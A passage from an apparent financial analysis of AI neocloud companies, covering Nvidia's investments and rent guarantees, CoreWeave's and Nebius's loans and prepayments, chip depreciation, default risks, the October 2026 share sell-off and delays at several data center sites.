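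Nvidia has a clear reason to support these buyers. If it sold only to hyperscalers, a few companies with their own alternatives could push it to lower its prices. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are all designing chips to replace some of their Nvidia purchases. Tunguz points out that neoclouds design no competing chips. In the quarter to October 25, 2026, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data center products, 71% more than a year earlier. Other customers bought $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier.

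However, the $47.5 billion figure overstates Nvidia's independence from hyperscalers. It includes sales to ordinary businesses and governments, and Peddie notes that hyperscalers running AI clouds also contribute to it. Microsoft also ends up using much of what the neoclouds buy. Nvidia still benefits, because the capacity Microsoft rents from Nebius or Nscale runs on Nvidia's GPUs rather than Microsoft's own chips.

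### Nvidia as shareholder, customer and guarantor

The table shows Nvidia's main known deals with individual companies. Most of the amounts come from measuredai, and the Nebius figure comes from *'That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was'* (Gioino, 2026).

| Company | Nvidia's role | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Customer: will buy cloud services, including unsold capacity, through 2032 | September 2025 | $6.3 billion |
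| CoreWeave | Shareholder: bought shares at $87.20 each | January 2026 | $2 billion |
| Nebius | Shareholder | Held at the end of June 2026 | About $329 million |
| Lambda | Customer: rents 10,000 GPUs for four years | 2025 | $1.3 billion |
| Lambda | Customer: rents another 8,000 GPUs | 2025 | $200 million |
| Nscale | Guarantor: covers the first five years' rent at Ward County | Lease signed October 2025 | Up to $860.3 million |
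| Crusoe | Shareholder: one of several investors in a $1.375 billion round | October 2025 | Nvidia's part undisclosed |

Nvidia has since turned its purchases into a standard offer. In July 2026 it began promising to rent unused GPUs back from neoclouds at a fixed rate, which gives lenders some assurance that the machines will earn money. Nvidia (2026) reported $36 billion of these "AI cloud agreements" in its filing for the quarter to July 26. The neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia commits to renting capacity on it. The neocloud can take that capacity back whenever another customer offers more, which reduces Nvidia's commitment. In return, Nvidia may receive a share of what the other customers pay, on top of its profit from selling the chips, but it has to pay rent if demand is weak.

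Nvidia's guarantees cover rent that neoclouds owe their landlords. In July 2026, Nvidia could have owed at most $3.5 billion under these guarantees, and the neoclouds had set aside $712 million to reduce its risk. In August, Nvidia added a much larger guarantee for a data center campus in Pike County, Ohio, which OpenAI will lease from SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed developer. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia will cover up to $105 billion of its rent and power payments. The guarantee takes effect in nine phases as the buildings are finished, with the first expected in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, and ends if OpenAI earns a high enough credit rating.

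In exchange, the Ohio site will host only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expects each generation of equipment installed there to bring in $150 to $200 billion in sales, more than the whole guarantee. The condition also closes 4.25 GW of planned capacity to rival chips, possibly for decades.

By October 25, Nvidia's maximum liability under all its guarantees had risen to $118 billion, though it had paid nothing, according to EconoTimes. Excluding the Ohio site, the total was about $13 billion, nearly four times the July figure for neoclouds' leases. Nvidia has also joined six financial firms in a $500 billion program to fund AI infrastructure, and may backstop up to $125 billion of it.

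#### What happened when Nvidia's chief executive left

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had championed these deals, resigned on November 12, 2026. CoreWeave's shares fell about 9% that day and Nebius's fell 16%. This is weaker evidence of dependence on Nvidia because CoreWeave's shares had risen 25% the day before and Nebius published a disappointing forecast on the day of the fall. Joe Kaiser, an infrastructure investor, told Gioino that lenders finance CoreWeave because they know Nvidia has agreed in writing to backstop it, and that neoclouds would be at risk if lenders trusted that backstop less.

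Five days later Kress, then interim chief executive, said Nvidia would be selective about which companies it helped to finance. She wanted neoclouds to bring powered buildings and their own capital. She said this clarified existing terms and did not change policy, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Tunguz argues that putting pressure on neoclouds would return bargaining power to the hyperscalers, and notes that other customers' share of data center sales had already slipped from 45.3% to 44.1%. Kress's remarks cannot explain that fall, because the quarter in which it occurred ended more than three weeks before she spoke. The board reinstated Huang on November 23, as Dotson (2026) reported in *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO*, and he may return to a more generous approach.

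### Is the money circular?

Critics worry that Nvidia is paying for its own sales. Suppose it buys $1 billion of new shares in a neocloud, which spends all of the money on Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so the GPUs cost it about $250 million to make. It has in effect bought $1 billion of shares for about $250 million. It also reports $1 billion of revenue, although no outside customer has yet paid for any computing.

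Suppose the neocloud borrows another $3 billion to buy more GPUs, and the lender agrees because Nvidia has promised to rent any capacity the neocloud cannot sell. The neocloud repays the loan with revenue from customers. If there are too few customers, rent from Nvidia covers the shortfall, so Nvidia ends up paying for part of a sale it has already recorded.

Supporters of these deals reply that end customers pay for the service. CoreWeave's figures mostly support this, and most of the money circulating through the deals comes from outside Nvidia. Nvidia's $2 billion share purchase in January equals 6% or 7% of the $30 to $35 billion that CoreWeave expected to invest in 2026. Nvidia's $6.3 billion commitment is less than 5% of CoreWeave's $132.5 billion backlog, and Microsoft provided most of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Across the industry, the $36 billion of AI cloud agreements in July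 was less than Nvidia's non-hyperscaler customers spent in the following quarter.

The reply is weaker when the end customer is an AI developer that Nvidia also funds. Nvidia can invest in a lab, which pays a neocloud, which buys Nvidia's chips. Tunguz (2026) estimated in August that Nvidia's equity stakes in startups and neoclouds that buy its chips totaled $101 billion. Nvidia has also given its customers about 60 days to pay instead of 45. The lab can support this chain if it earns enough from its users, but not for long if it relies on new investment to pay its bills.

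Nvidia would have to pay out on its backstops when demand for computing fell, and its chip sales would probably be falling at the same time. It could afford a great deal, since the $118 billion total is less than two quarters of its recent profit and the payments would be spread over many years. But a neocloud in trouble would need more help just when Nvidia had reason to offer less. Circular deals seem a bigger problem for lenders who rely on Nvidia's backstops than for the accuracy of Nvidia's reported sales, which are mostly to customers with their own money.

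### Google's and AMD's chips

Some neoclouds run non-Nvidia chips. Fluidstack operates clusters for Anthropic that use tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google designs for itself and now places in other companies' data centers. Crusoe announced in June 2025 that it would buy about $400 million of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. TensorWave, a smaller neocloud in Las Vegas, built its business entirely on AMD chips.

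These cases show that a neocloud can work without Nvidia, but Fluidstack depends heavily on Google instead, which supplies its chips and guarantees its rent. The AMD purchases are small. At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion in computing hardware per gigawatt, $400 million would equip about 13 MW.

Software slows the shift away from Nvidia. Many customers wrote their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on GPUs, and moving to another chip takes time and skilled engineers. For this reason, Kaiser expects Nvidia to continue to dominate AI training for at least two or three years. The largest labs can adapt their software, as Anthropic's use of TPUs shows. A neocloud that wants many smaller customers has less choice of chips, because most of those customers will ask for Nvidia.

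### What control of power is worth without chips

A company that controls power can prepare a site and lease it to a customer that brings its own chips, without needing a chip supplier's consent. Crusoe did this at Abilene, where Oracle supplied the chips, and it could sell the Wyoming site to Google, which has chips of its own. But a company that only leases out the site gives up most of the revenue. Core Scientific, for example, earns about an eighth as much per megawatt as CoreWeave.

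Companies with access to electricity have some leverage over Nvidia too, because chips are useless without it. Nvidia has signed $20 billion of data center leases, lasting about 15 years each, that it expects to pass on to other companies. Because it is taking on leases to make room for its products, Nvidia has reason to treat companies with ready sites well.

A company that wants to run its own cloud at gigawatt scale has much less freedom. It needs hundreds of thousands of chips, which only a few suppliers can provide, and it may need the supplier's guarantee before lenders will finance them. It can use competing offers from AMD or Google to bargain with Nvidia, but it has to buy from at least one of them. The supplier has less influence once the chips are running. Nvidia's AI cloud agreements let the neocloud sell to other customers, so Nvidia influences which clusters get built more than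 who rents them.

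## Who pays for the construction, and who bears the losses?

Jensen Huang estimates that a gigawatt of AI data center capacity costs $50 to $60 billion, including the chips, while Epoch AI estimates $44 billion. Either figure is several times the annual revenue of CoreWeave, the largest neocloud. CoreWeave expects revenue of $13 to $13.3 billion in 2026 and capital spending of $37 to $39 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Lenders, shareholders, landlords and customers supply the rest of the money.

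### How a contract becomes a loan

Suppose a customer signs a take-or-pay contract to rent a cluster for five years. The neocloud sets up a subsidiary to hold the contract and the machines, and asks banks or investment funds to lend against both. The subsidiary spends the loan on GPUs, networking and installation. Once the machines pass the customer's tests, the customer starts paying rent, usually into an account that the lenders control. The rent covers running costs first, then interest and repayments, and the neocloud keeps what is left. If all goes well, it has repaid the loan by the end of the contract and owns the used machines free of debt.

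Most of these loans are delayed-draw term loans. The lenders commit a fixed sum at the start, and the neocloud borrows it in stages as equipment arrives, so it does not pay full interest on money it cannot use yet. CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan in August 2026, had until December to draw on it, and owed a fee of 0.5% a year on the undrawn part, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). Leaving the whole sum undrawn for three months would have cost about $3 million, compared with about $50 million if CoreWeave had borrowed it all on the first day at its average interest rate of 7.9%.

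Drawing a loan in stages also protects lenders. Lambda's lenders pay out only as each data hall switches on, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026), so they have less money at risk if a building is late.

Lenders care a great deal about who signed the contract. CoreWeave took out three of these loans in 2026. The interest rate is a set margin above SOFR, the US benchmark rate for secured overnight loans, except on part of the March loan, which has a fixed rate of about 5.9%.

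| Loan | Customers whose rent repays it | Margin over SOFR | Moody's rating | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8.5 billion, March | Meta | 2.25 points | A3 (investment grade) | March 2032 |
| $3.1 billion, May | Two large customers without investment-grade ratings | 4.50 points | Ba2 (below investment grade) | After about 5.5 years |
| $2.6 billion, August | AI, financial and technology companies | 5.50 points | Ba2 (below investment grade) | September 2031 |

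CoreWeave did not name the customer when it announced the March loan, but Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) identified contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion. The contracts are worth more than twice the loan, so Meta's payments could repay it even if they fell well short of the contracts' full value.

CoreWeave borrowed for similar equipment in March and May, but its margin over SOFR was 2.25 percentage points higher in May. Most of the difference probably comes from the customers' credit. The March loan, which relied on rent from Meta, was also non-recourse, so if the rent stops, lenders can claim the subsidiary's assets but cannot pursue the rest of CoreWeave. Lenders usually charge more for that, so the gap may understate how much they value Meta's credit. On $1 billion of borrowing, 2.25 points is $22.5 million a year. A young AI developer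 that rents from a neocloud will tend to pay for its weaker credit through higher rent, a larger deposit or both.

Lenders took a different risk with the August loan. It lasts about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average three (CoreWeave, 2026). Lenders are therefore counting on the original customers to renew, or new ones to replace them, for the last two years. CoreWeave's co-founder Brannin McBee said the loan would let the company serve a wider range of customers, including businesses that prefer shorter agreements. Of the three loans, it is the most promising for smaller developers but also the most expensive.

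### Bonds, convertible notes and new shares

Loans against contracts rarely cover everything a neocloud needs. The parent company can raise more by selling unsecured bonds, which give holders a claim on the company but not on particular machines. If the company fails, secured lenders are repaid first from the machines pledged to them. The parent can also sell convertible notes, which investors can exchange for shares. It usually pays less interest on these because investors gain if the share price rises. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave sold $4.2 billion of convertible notes and set up a program to sell up to 35 million new shares. The company never has to repay money raised by selling new shares, but existing shareholders own less of the business.

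Yields on some CoreWeave bonds rose above 16% that autumn, Wheatley (2026) reported in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*. A bond's yield rises when its price falls. CoreWeave pays no more on bonds it has already sold, but buyers of new ones would expect a similar return. CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts in November that the company did not intend to sell more unsecured parent-level debt at those yields through 2027.

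CoreWeave planned another loan against customer contracts instead, and expected it to get an investment-grade rating. Early talks pointed to a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half that of its riskier bonds, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). Investors were evidently still willing to lend against a strong customer's promise to pay, but wanted a much higher return to lend on CoreWeave's own credit.

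### Who paid for the buildings at Abilene?

Buildings last longer than chips and are easier to lease to someone else, so property investors and banks often finance them separately from the chips. In October 2024 Crusoe formed a $3.4 billion joint venture with two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, to pay for the first two buildings at Abilene. The partners raised another $11.6 billion in May 2025 for the other six. JPMorgan lent more than $9 billion of the $15 billion total, and most of the rest was the partners' own money.

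This comes to about $12.5 million per megawatt of the site's planned power, or $18 million per megawatt of computing equipment. It doesn't cover the chips, on which the Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend about $40 billion, so Oracle was taking on a much larger bill than the building's owners.

The joint venture's income is the rent Oracle pays under a lease of about 15 years. If OpenAI stopped paying Oracle, Oracle would still owe that rent and would own several hundred thousand GPUs with no user. The joint venture would lose money only if Oracle also defaulted, and JPMorgan would lose money only after the partners had lost their own investment. A bank can therefore finance a site built for OpenAI while relying mainly on Oracle's credit.

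Crusoe did not need to find $15 billion. It earned money from development and construction, later sold most of its share in the campus, and could use the proceeds to start other projects. It has also raised money as a company. Investors valued it at just over $10 billion when it raised $1.375 billion in October 2025, and at about $30.9 billion in September 2026. The following month it arranged a $700 million facility to borrow against gas generators, which are useful collateral because a lender could move them to another site. These sums would build only a small part of a gigawatt campus, but they let Crusoe control land, order equipment and pay staff until a customer and larger investors arrive.

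### Google's guarantees for Fluidstack

Fluidstack had no comparable tenant to offer when it began leasing large sites. Its landlords, several of them bitcoin miners, needed to borrow to build, and few lenders would accept a young cloud company's promise to pay rent for ten years. Google therefore guaranteed the leases. Second Order by TKN describes how this allows the landlords to raise debt for each project.

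In August 2025, Fluidstack signed ten-year leases with TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner, at its site in western New York. Google agreed to cover up to $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations in return for the right to buy a stake of about 14% in TeraWulf. In October, TeraWulf sold $3.2 billion of bonds at 7.75% interest to pay for construction. The bonds matched the guarantee in size, so investors were in effect lending against Google's promise, although they charged far more interest than Google would pay on its own debt.

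Google spent nothing up front and gained an option on TeraWulf's shares, as well as another site where customers could use its TPUs. Fluidstack gained a building. If Fluidstack fails, Google will have to pay but may be able to use the space itself, so its risk is smaller than an ordinary insurer's.

A guarantee does not always secure funding for construction. TensorWave, the neocloud that runs only AMD chips, has a $6.5 billion lease at a Texas campus owned by the developer Fermi. The lease relies on AMD's credit, but Second Order by TKN reported in October 2026 that construction of the hall was still unfunded.

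### When customers become lenders

Customers have become a major source of funding. When a customer prepays for capacity, the neocloud can spend the cash on chips and owes the customer computing instead of interest.

CoreWeave's release for the third quarter of 2026 shows why it wanted this money. Revenue reached $3.66 billion, 168% more than a year earlier, and the company made an operating profit of $207 million. But it owed $846 million in interest for the quarter, about four times that profit, and lost $709 million overall. It had about $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September.

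CoreWeave's operations generated $1.98 billion in cash in the quarter, according to Global Data Center Hub's reading of the company's accounts. Customers' advance payments contributed $2.13 billion. Without them, operations would have used slightly more cash than they brought in, partly because other customers had not yet paid their bills. CoreWeave spent $9.44 billion in cash on equipment that quarter and borrowed to cover most of the shortfall.

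On November 10, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the company expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the next three months. That would almost match what it spent on equipment in the third quarter. More than $3 billion of it relates to machines already running, so less than $6 billion relates to new capacity. Intrator expects prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia to supply most of the capital CoreWeave needs in 2027.

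Global Data Center Hub calls prepayments the cheapest capital available to CoreWeave, provided the company is not giving customers a hidden discount in return. But a customer that has paid for its first year in advance sends no cash during that year, when the neocloud still has to pay its lenders, staff and electricity bills. And because the neocloud owes the customer a service, it could face a dispute over refunds if the building is late.

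Nebius reported in its third-quarter shareholder letter that customer prepayments covered more than 100% of the related capital spending on qualifying contracts. On those contracts, the customer pays for all the equipment before using it, and Nebius keeps the equipment when the contract ends. The figure does not cover everything Nebius is building. In October, Nebius took a $3.5 billion bridge loan from Citi, which it must repay within 364 days. The interest margin rises every 90 days, so Nebius has good reason to replace the loan quickly with longer-term debt.

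A customer may prepay for a neocloud's data center because it has no quicker way to get the chips, and prepaying secures its place ahead of customers that offer only monthly rent. But if the neocloud fails before delivering, the customer may have to seek repayment alongside other creditors, unless the contract gives it a claim on the equipment. Only a company with a lot of cash can prepay. A new AI developer could perhaps afford the rent on 10 MW but not two years of it in advance, so the spread of prepayments helps hyperscalers and well-funded labs get capacity first.

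### What 100 megawatts costs and earns

At Huang's figure, 100 MW costs $5 to $6 billion to build and equip. Nebius reported that its new contracts bring in more than $25 million a year per megawatt, which would be more than $2.5 billion a year for 100 MW. CoreWeave expects to end 2026 with more than 1.85 GW active and annualized revenue of $20 to $21 billion, an average of about $11 million per megawatt. The table applies both revenue figures per megawatt to the same cost and assumes that the owner borrows the full amount at 7.9%.

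| For 100 MW | At Nebius's new-contract price | At CoreWeave's average price |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per year | $2.5 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Cost to build and equip | $5–6 billion | $5–6 billion |
| First-year interest | $395–474 million | $395–474 million |
| Interest as a share of revenue | 16–19% | 36–43% |
| Time for revenue to equal the cost | 24–29 months | 4.5–5.5 years |

The right-hand column is somewhat unfair to CoreWeave, which leases almost all its buildings and so does not pay the full cost of a site, but it shows how much depends on the price. At the lower price, a five-year contract may end at about the time its total revenue equals the cost of the site, before interest and running costs. At the higher price, the owner could pay interest at the first-year rate and still take in enough to cover the cost of the site in 28 to 36 months. Electricity would make little difference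 to either result, since running 100 MW all year at six cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $53 million.

Nebius reports a shorter payback period, about 19 months. At $25 million per megawatt a year, 19 months of revenue is about $40 million per megawatt, or $40 billion per gigawatt, well below Huang's figure. One likely reason is that Nebius leases its main operating sites. A landlord paid for those buildings, so their cost appears in Nebius's accounts as rent, not capital spending.

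Epoch AI estimates that computing hardware costs about $30 million per megawatt. If Nebius has to recover only that cost, it could do so in 19 months even after spending about a quarter of its revenue on rent, power and staff. The payback time also depends on what Nebius means by a megawatt. If it counts only the power used by computing equipment, and the site draws 1.2 times as much, annual revenue of $25 million per megawatt falls to about $21 million per megawatt of site power, and fully recovering the cost Huang gives would take 29 to 35 months.

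Nebius's figure also comes from contracts signed when computing was scarce. The company was signing at $20 to $25 million per megawatt in the second quarter, while its average for 2026 was nearer $12 million. A lender who assumes that every future megawatt will earn $25 million is relying on the shortage continuing as well as on Nebius.

### How fast do the chips lose value?

These calculations all leave out what the chips will be worth when the first contract ends. Neoclouds spread the cost of a chip over its expected life, which is called depreciation. CoreWeave uses six years. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before 2008, argued in November 2025 that two or three years would be more realistic because Nvidia releases better chips so often. Burry was writing about hyperscalers, but his objection applies more strongly to neoclouds, which have borrowed more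 relative to their income.

Depreciation on a 100 MW site with $3 billion of computing hardware would be $500 million a year if the hardware lasts six years, and $1 billion if it lasts three. At CoreWeave's average price, the site would earn $1.1 billion a year. With a six-year life, that would cover depreciation and interest and leave $100 to $200 million for rent, power and staff. With a three-year life, the site would make a loss even before those expenses. At Nebius's price, it could make a profit in either case.

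Rental prices in 2026 supported the longer estimate. CoreWeave's managers said prices rose by about 25% across its products in July and by another 10% later in the quarter. They said rents for its older Ampere and Hopper chips were 30% to 50% higher than in the second quarter. Nvidia introduced the Ampere generation in 2020, so customers were paying more for a six-year-old design than a few months earlier. Intrator told analysts in August that older chips were renting at prices last seen years before, according to Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026). These claims come from a seller's earnings calls, not an index, but the market rent for an H100 also rose 36% in the year to May 2026.

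That is hard to reconcile with a useful life of two or three years, because nobody would pay more for an Ampere chip in 2026 if newer chips had made it nearly worthless. But a shortage can raise the rent for almost any working machine, and Global Data Center Hub expects this part of CoreWeave's income to disappear when supply catches up. CoreWeave also cannot charge the higher prices for machines it has already rented out on multi-year contracts at a fixed rate.

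Scarce power can also shorten a chip's life, because an old chip uses electricity that a better one could use. In late 2024 CoreWeave ran nearly 700 GPUs per megawatt. At the H100 rent of $2.65 an hour, these would bring in about $16 million a year. Replacing them with new machines at Nebius's price would add about $9 million a year, but the new hardware would cost around $30 million and take more than three years to pay for itself. If the H100 rent fell to $1 an hour, the old machines would earn only $6 million a year, and the new ones would pay for themselves in a little over a year and a half, assuming that rents for the newest chips held up. Owners therefore have reason to keep old chips in service while their rents are high, but could retire many at once if those rents fell.

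A six-year life therefore looks reasonable for chips bought in 2020 but is unproven for those bought in 2026. Burry's critique would be stronger if rents had fallen as each new generation arrived. The lenders in the August loan are relying on the longer estimate, since they will need the GPUs to earn a decent rent in 2030 and 2031.

### What happens if a customer stops paying?

Suppose a neocloud has built 100 MW for $5 billion, with $4 billion from lenders and $1 billion of its own. Its only customer defaults after two years, when the neocloud still owes the lenders $2.5 billion and has three years to repay them. If another customer will pay $25 million per megawatt a year, the site earns $2.5 billion a year and nobody loses much beyond a few months' rent. If the market price has dropped to $8 million, the site will earn $2.4 billion over the three years, which is less than the remaining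 debt even before interest, power and staff.

In the second case the neocloud's shareholders lose first, because the site will probably never return the $1 billion they put in. If the loan is non-recourse, the lenders can take the machines but must bear any remaining shortfall themselves. With a recourse loan, they can demand the shortfall from the parent company, which has to pay it out of other customers' rent. About $41.6 billion of CoreWeave's $46.9 billion of debt is recourse, according to Global Data Center Hub, so a large default would probably spread beyond one subsidiary. That would put unsecured bondholders at risk, because secured lenders would have the first claim on most of the valuable equipment.

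Landlords can also lose money. A neocloud that leases its building owes rent even if its customer doesn't pay, and a landlord that loses the neocloud as a tenant must still repay its mortgage or bond. At Fluidstack's sites, Google would step in if this happened. Nvidia has promised similar help to some neoclouds, and at Abilene, Oracle is the intermediary between OpenAI and the building's owners.

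The main danger is that labs would default when rents for compute were low. A lab is most likely to miss its payments if demand for AI disappoints or investors stop funding it, and other labs would probably be cutting back at the same time. Take-or-pay terms protect a neocloud well if a customer such as Microsoft or Meta no longer needs the capacity but can still afford it, and much less if the customer cannot pay. CoreWeave took out an earlier $2.6 billion loan to buy equipment for its agreement with OpenAI, and lenders on a deal like that depend on that one lab's finances, even if they never lend to it directly.

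CoreWeave's revenue backlog of $132.5 billion is nearly three times its debt. That ratio overstates the margin of safety, because the company still has to pay for much of the equipment needed to earn the revenue. CoreWeave had about 2.9 GW contracted but not yet active at the end of September. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, the computing hardware for that capacity would cost about $87 billion.

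CoreWeave's guidance for the next quarter is a little more encouraging. The company expects interest of $1.05 to $1.15 billion and adjusted operating income, which excludes share-based pay, of $747 to $847 million. At the midpoints, that income would fall about $300 million short of covering interest, compared with a shortfall of $467 million in the third quarter.

### The October sell-off and the 80% forecast

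In October 2026 investors lost a great deal of money on neoclouds even though no large customer defaulted. CoreWeave's shares fell by more than 40% that month as it became a focus for fears of an AI bubble, according to trend's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026). Wheatley points to worries that rising interest rates were making capital harder to get. A lower share price makes issuing shares a more expensive way to fund new data centers, though it doesn't shut down existing ones.

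Smaller companies were less able to wait. Firmus, which rents out Nvidia GPUs in Australia and Singapore, abandoned its stock market listing in October with up to $550 million in chip payments due by December. ChronoScale spent $45.6 million in the quarter to August to provide services for which it billed $41.5 million.

A forecast published in the middle of the month by Gartner, a research and advisory firm, added to the alarm. Some headlines said that 80% of neoclouds would collapse by 2030, and *Gartner Predicts 80% Of Neocloud Companies Will Collapse By 2030* (Scott, 2026) connected the forecast with double-digit falls in the shares of CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN and Hut 8. Gartner's actual forecast was milder, that more than 80% of neoclouds would struggle to stay independent. ServerNews' *Gartner* (2026), which followed a report in The Register, explained that most would leave the market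 or be absorbed by competitors because their spending on AI infrastructure up to 2030 could exceed their revenue. The forecast is unlikely to have caused the whole fall in share prices, since neocloud stocks were already dropping on October 14 over CoreWeave's debt.

A company can spend more than it earns without failing if the money buys equipment that will bring in rent for years. CoreWeave will spend nearly three times its revenue in 2026, and much of that spending is for capacity that has yet to earn anything. The gap becomes more serious if a company has to keep spending at that rate to replace chips after it stops growing, or if it cannot borrow to cover the gap until the rent arrives.

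Gartner (2026) was more upbeat in June, when it described neoclouds as gaining ground through better performance on AI work, flexible terms and often lower prices. Both views can be right, because a market can grow while most of its companies disappear. Synergy Research Group, which tracks cloud spending, expected neocloud revenue to rise from $23 billion in 2025 to nearly eight times as much in 2030. Fierce Network's *Neoclouds ride a runaway revenue growth train to 2030* reported this forecast alongside an expected wave of failures and acquisitions.

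The 80% is also a share of companies, not of computing capacity. A few large neoclouds dominate the market, so dozens of small ones could close or be sold without much effect on the supply of chips. Their lenders and shareholders would take losses, but a buyer could keep the machines running and perhaps charge less rent because it had paid less for them. If the buyer were a hyperscaler with its own AI models, an AI developer that had rented from the small neocloud would now be renting from a rival.

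## Is the promised capacity delivered on time?

Neoclouds often deliver late. At most of the sites in the table, capacity arrived months after the promised date or has not arrived yet, and at one the grid cannot supply power until the 2030s.

| Site | Promised | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, a leased site | Second half of 2025 | Developer fell behind schedule | Construction |
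| DataOne and Nebius, Vineland, New Jersey, second building | 2026 | Part of the capacity moved to the second quarter of 2027 | Permits for on-site power |
| IREN, Texas, first building | Before August 2026 | Microsoft accepted it in August 2026 | Equipment |
| IREN, Texas, later buildings | End of 2026 | Some capacity now expected in January or February 2027 | Customer's design change, equipment |
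| Nscale, Loughton, Essex | First 50 MW by March 2027 | No grid power before the 2030s; Microsoft withdrew | Power |
| Nscale, Norway | 30 MW | 6.4 MW running in October 2026, six months behind schedule | Construction, equipment and regulation |
| Crusoe, Cheyenne, Wyoming | No delivery date | Paused in June 2026; Google bought the site in November | No customer |
| Crusoe, Abilene, Texas, first two buildings | Electricity in the first half of 2025 | On time, by Crusoe's account | None |

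The list overrepresents late sites because journalists and analysts write about them more than about punctual ones. Crusoe, a specialist, met its date at Abilene, but it had promised only to energize the buildings. They came into full use in September and December 2025.

### CoreWeave's late developer

CoreWeave leases almost all of its data centers, so it relies on other companies to finish them. In November 2025 its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told investors that one developer was behind schedule. CoreWeave cut the top of its revenue forecast for the year from $5.35 billion to $5.15 billion, or about 4%, according to Fierce Network's *CoreWeave preps for monster capex growth in 2026* (2025). Intrator said the customer's contract kept its full value, so CoreWeave would earn the money later.

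The delay also reduced CoreWeave's capital spending, which came to $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025, less than the company had expected. The company had another $6.9 billion in unfinished projects, $2.8 billion more than three months earlier.

CoreWeave recovered quickly. It had 590 MW active at the end of September 2025 and met its forecast of more than 850 MW by the end of the year, adding at least 260 MW in three months. CoreWeave already knew about the late site when it made the forecast, which made the target easier to meet. Still, a neocloud with dozens of leased buildings can keep growing while one of them is late.

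### Vineland, New Jersey

At Vineland, DataOne builds the data center, Nebius leases it and installs the GPUs, and Microsoft rents the computing under a $17.4 billion contract with Nebius. The second building is delayed.

DataOne planned to generate electricity at the site. According to Aterio, a research firm that combines satellite images with other records, the company had trouble getting permits for the generators it first chose. DataOne then decided to use fuel cells instead, but that change also needed approval, which caused a second delay. Aterio estimated that about 140 MW could slip into 2027, as reported in ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), which draws on Business Insider.

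Vineland's planning board approved the project's second phase on August 17, 2026 (Scott, 2026, *Vineland Planning Board Approves Phase 2 Expansion*). The power supply remained a problem after the vote. In September, regulators fined DataOne $1 million for running generators without the required permits.

The fine is small compared with the cost of the delay. At the $1.4 million a year per megawatt that Core Scientific earns as a landlord, DataOne would collect $1 million from 140 MW in about two days. Nebius has more to lose, because at CoreWeave's average revenue of about $11 million a year per megawatt, 140 MW would bring in nearly $130 million a month. A delay of four to six months would therefore postpone $500 million to $800 million of revenue. Nebius also owes Microsoft damages for late delivery.

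Nebius confirmed the problem in its third-quarter results on November 12. Revenue grew 571% from a year earlier, but data center delays held back growth, according to Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026). Part of the Vineland capacity is now due in the second quarter of 2027.

Nebius could have missed the date even if it had ordered its chips on time and hired good engineers, because it did not control the permits. Owning its sites, as it plans to do in Missouri and Pennsylvania, would give it more control over permitting, but it would then have to obtain the permits itself.

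### IREN's Texas buildings

Unlike DataOne, IREN started with land that had a power supply, because it used to be a bitcoin miner. It is building four data centers in Texas, named Horizon 1 to 4, under a $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft. The first was late because IREN could not get some of the equipment in time, and Microsoft accepted it in August 2026.

Later buildings are also behind schedule, and accounts of the cause differ. In November, IREN moved its target for reaching more than $4 billion in annualized revenue from the end of 2026 to January 2027, or possibly the end of February. It blamed a customer's design revision and supplier delivery timing. IREN did not name the customer. CNBC reported that Microsoft had asked for better networking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026).

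A networking change is unlikely to explain everything. Aterio found no backup generators or cooling systems at Horizon 4 in an October 21 satellite image, and the building would have needed both whichever network Microsoft chose. EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026) also mentioned concern about wiring at the unfinished site and put the possible delay at weeks or months.

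One or two months is a short delay for a project of this size, but IREN still has to increase its annualized AI cloud revenue fivefold by February to reach its new target. That revenue was $200 million in the third quarter, or $800 million at an annual rate.

### Nscale's sites in Essex and Norway

Nscale announced its Loughton data center in September 2025 as part of a wider agreement with Microsoft. The company promised 23,040 Nvidia GPUs and 50 MW of capacity, expandable to 90 MW, by the first quarter of 2027, as Wheatley reported in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (2026). But the local grid could not connect the site in time, and authorities have told Nscale not to expect power until the 2030s. The delay will therefore be at least two years and nine months unless Nscale finds another supply.

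The Telegraph reported on October 18, 2026, that Microsoft had since dropped its plan to be the site's main customer, but did not give Microsoft's reason (Dina, 2026, *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO*). Microsoft did not comment. An Nscale spokesman called the withdrawal an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" and said it had no effect on the companies' other contracts. Nscale is still looking for other ways to power the site.

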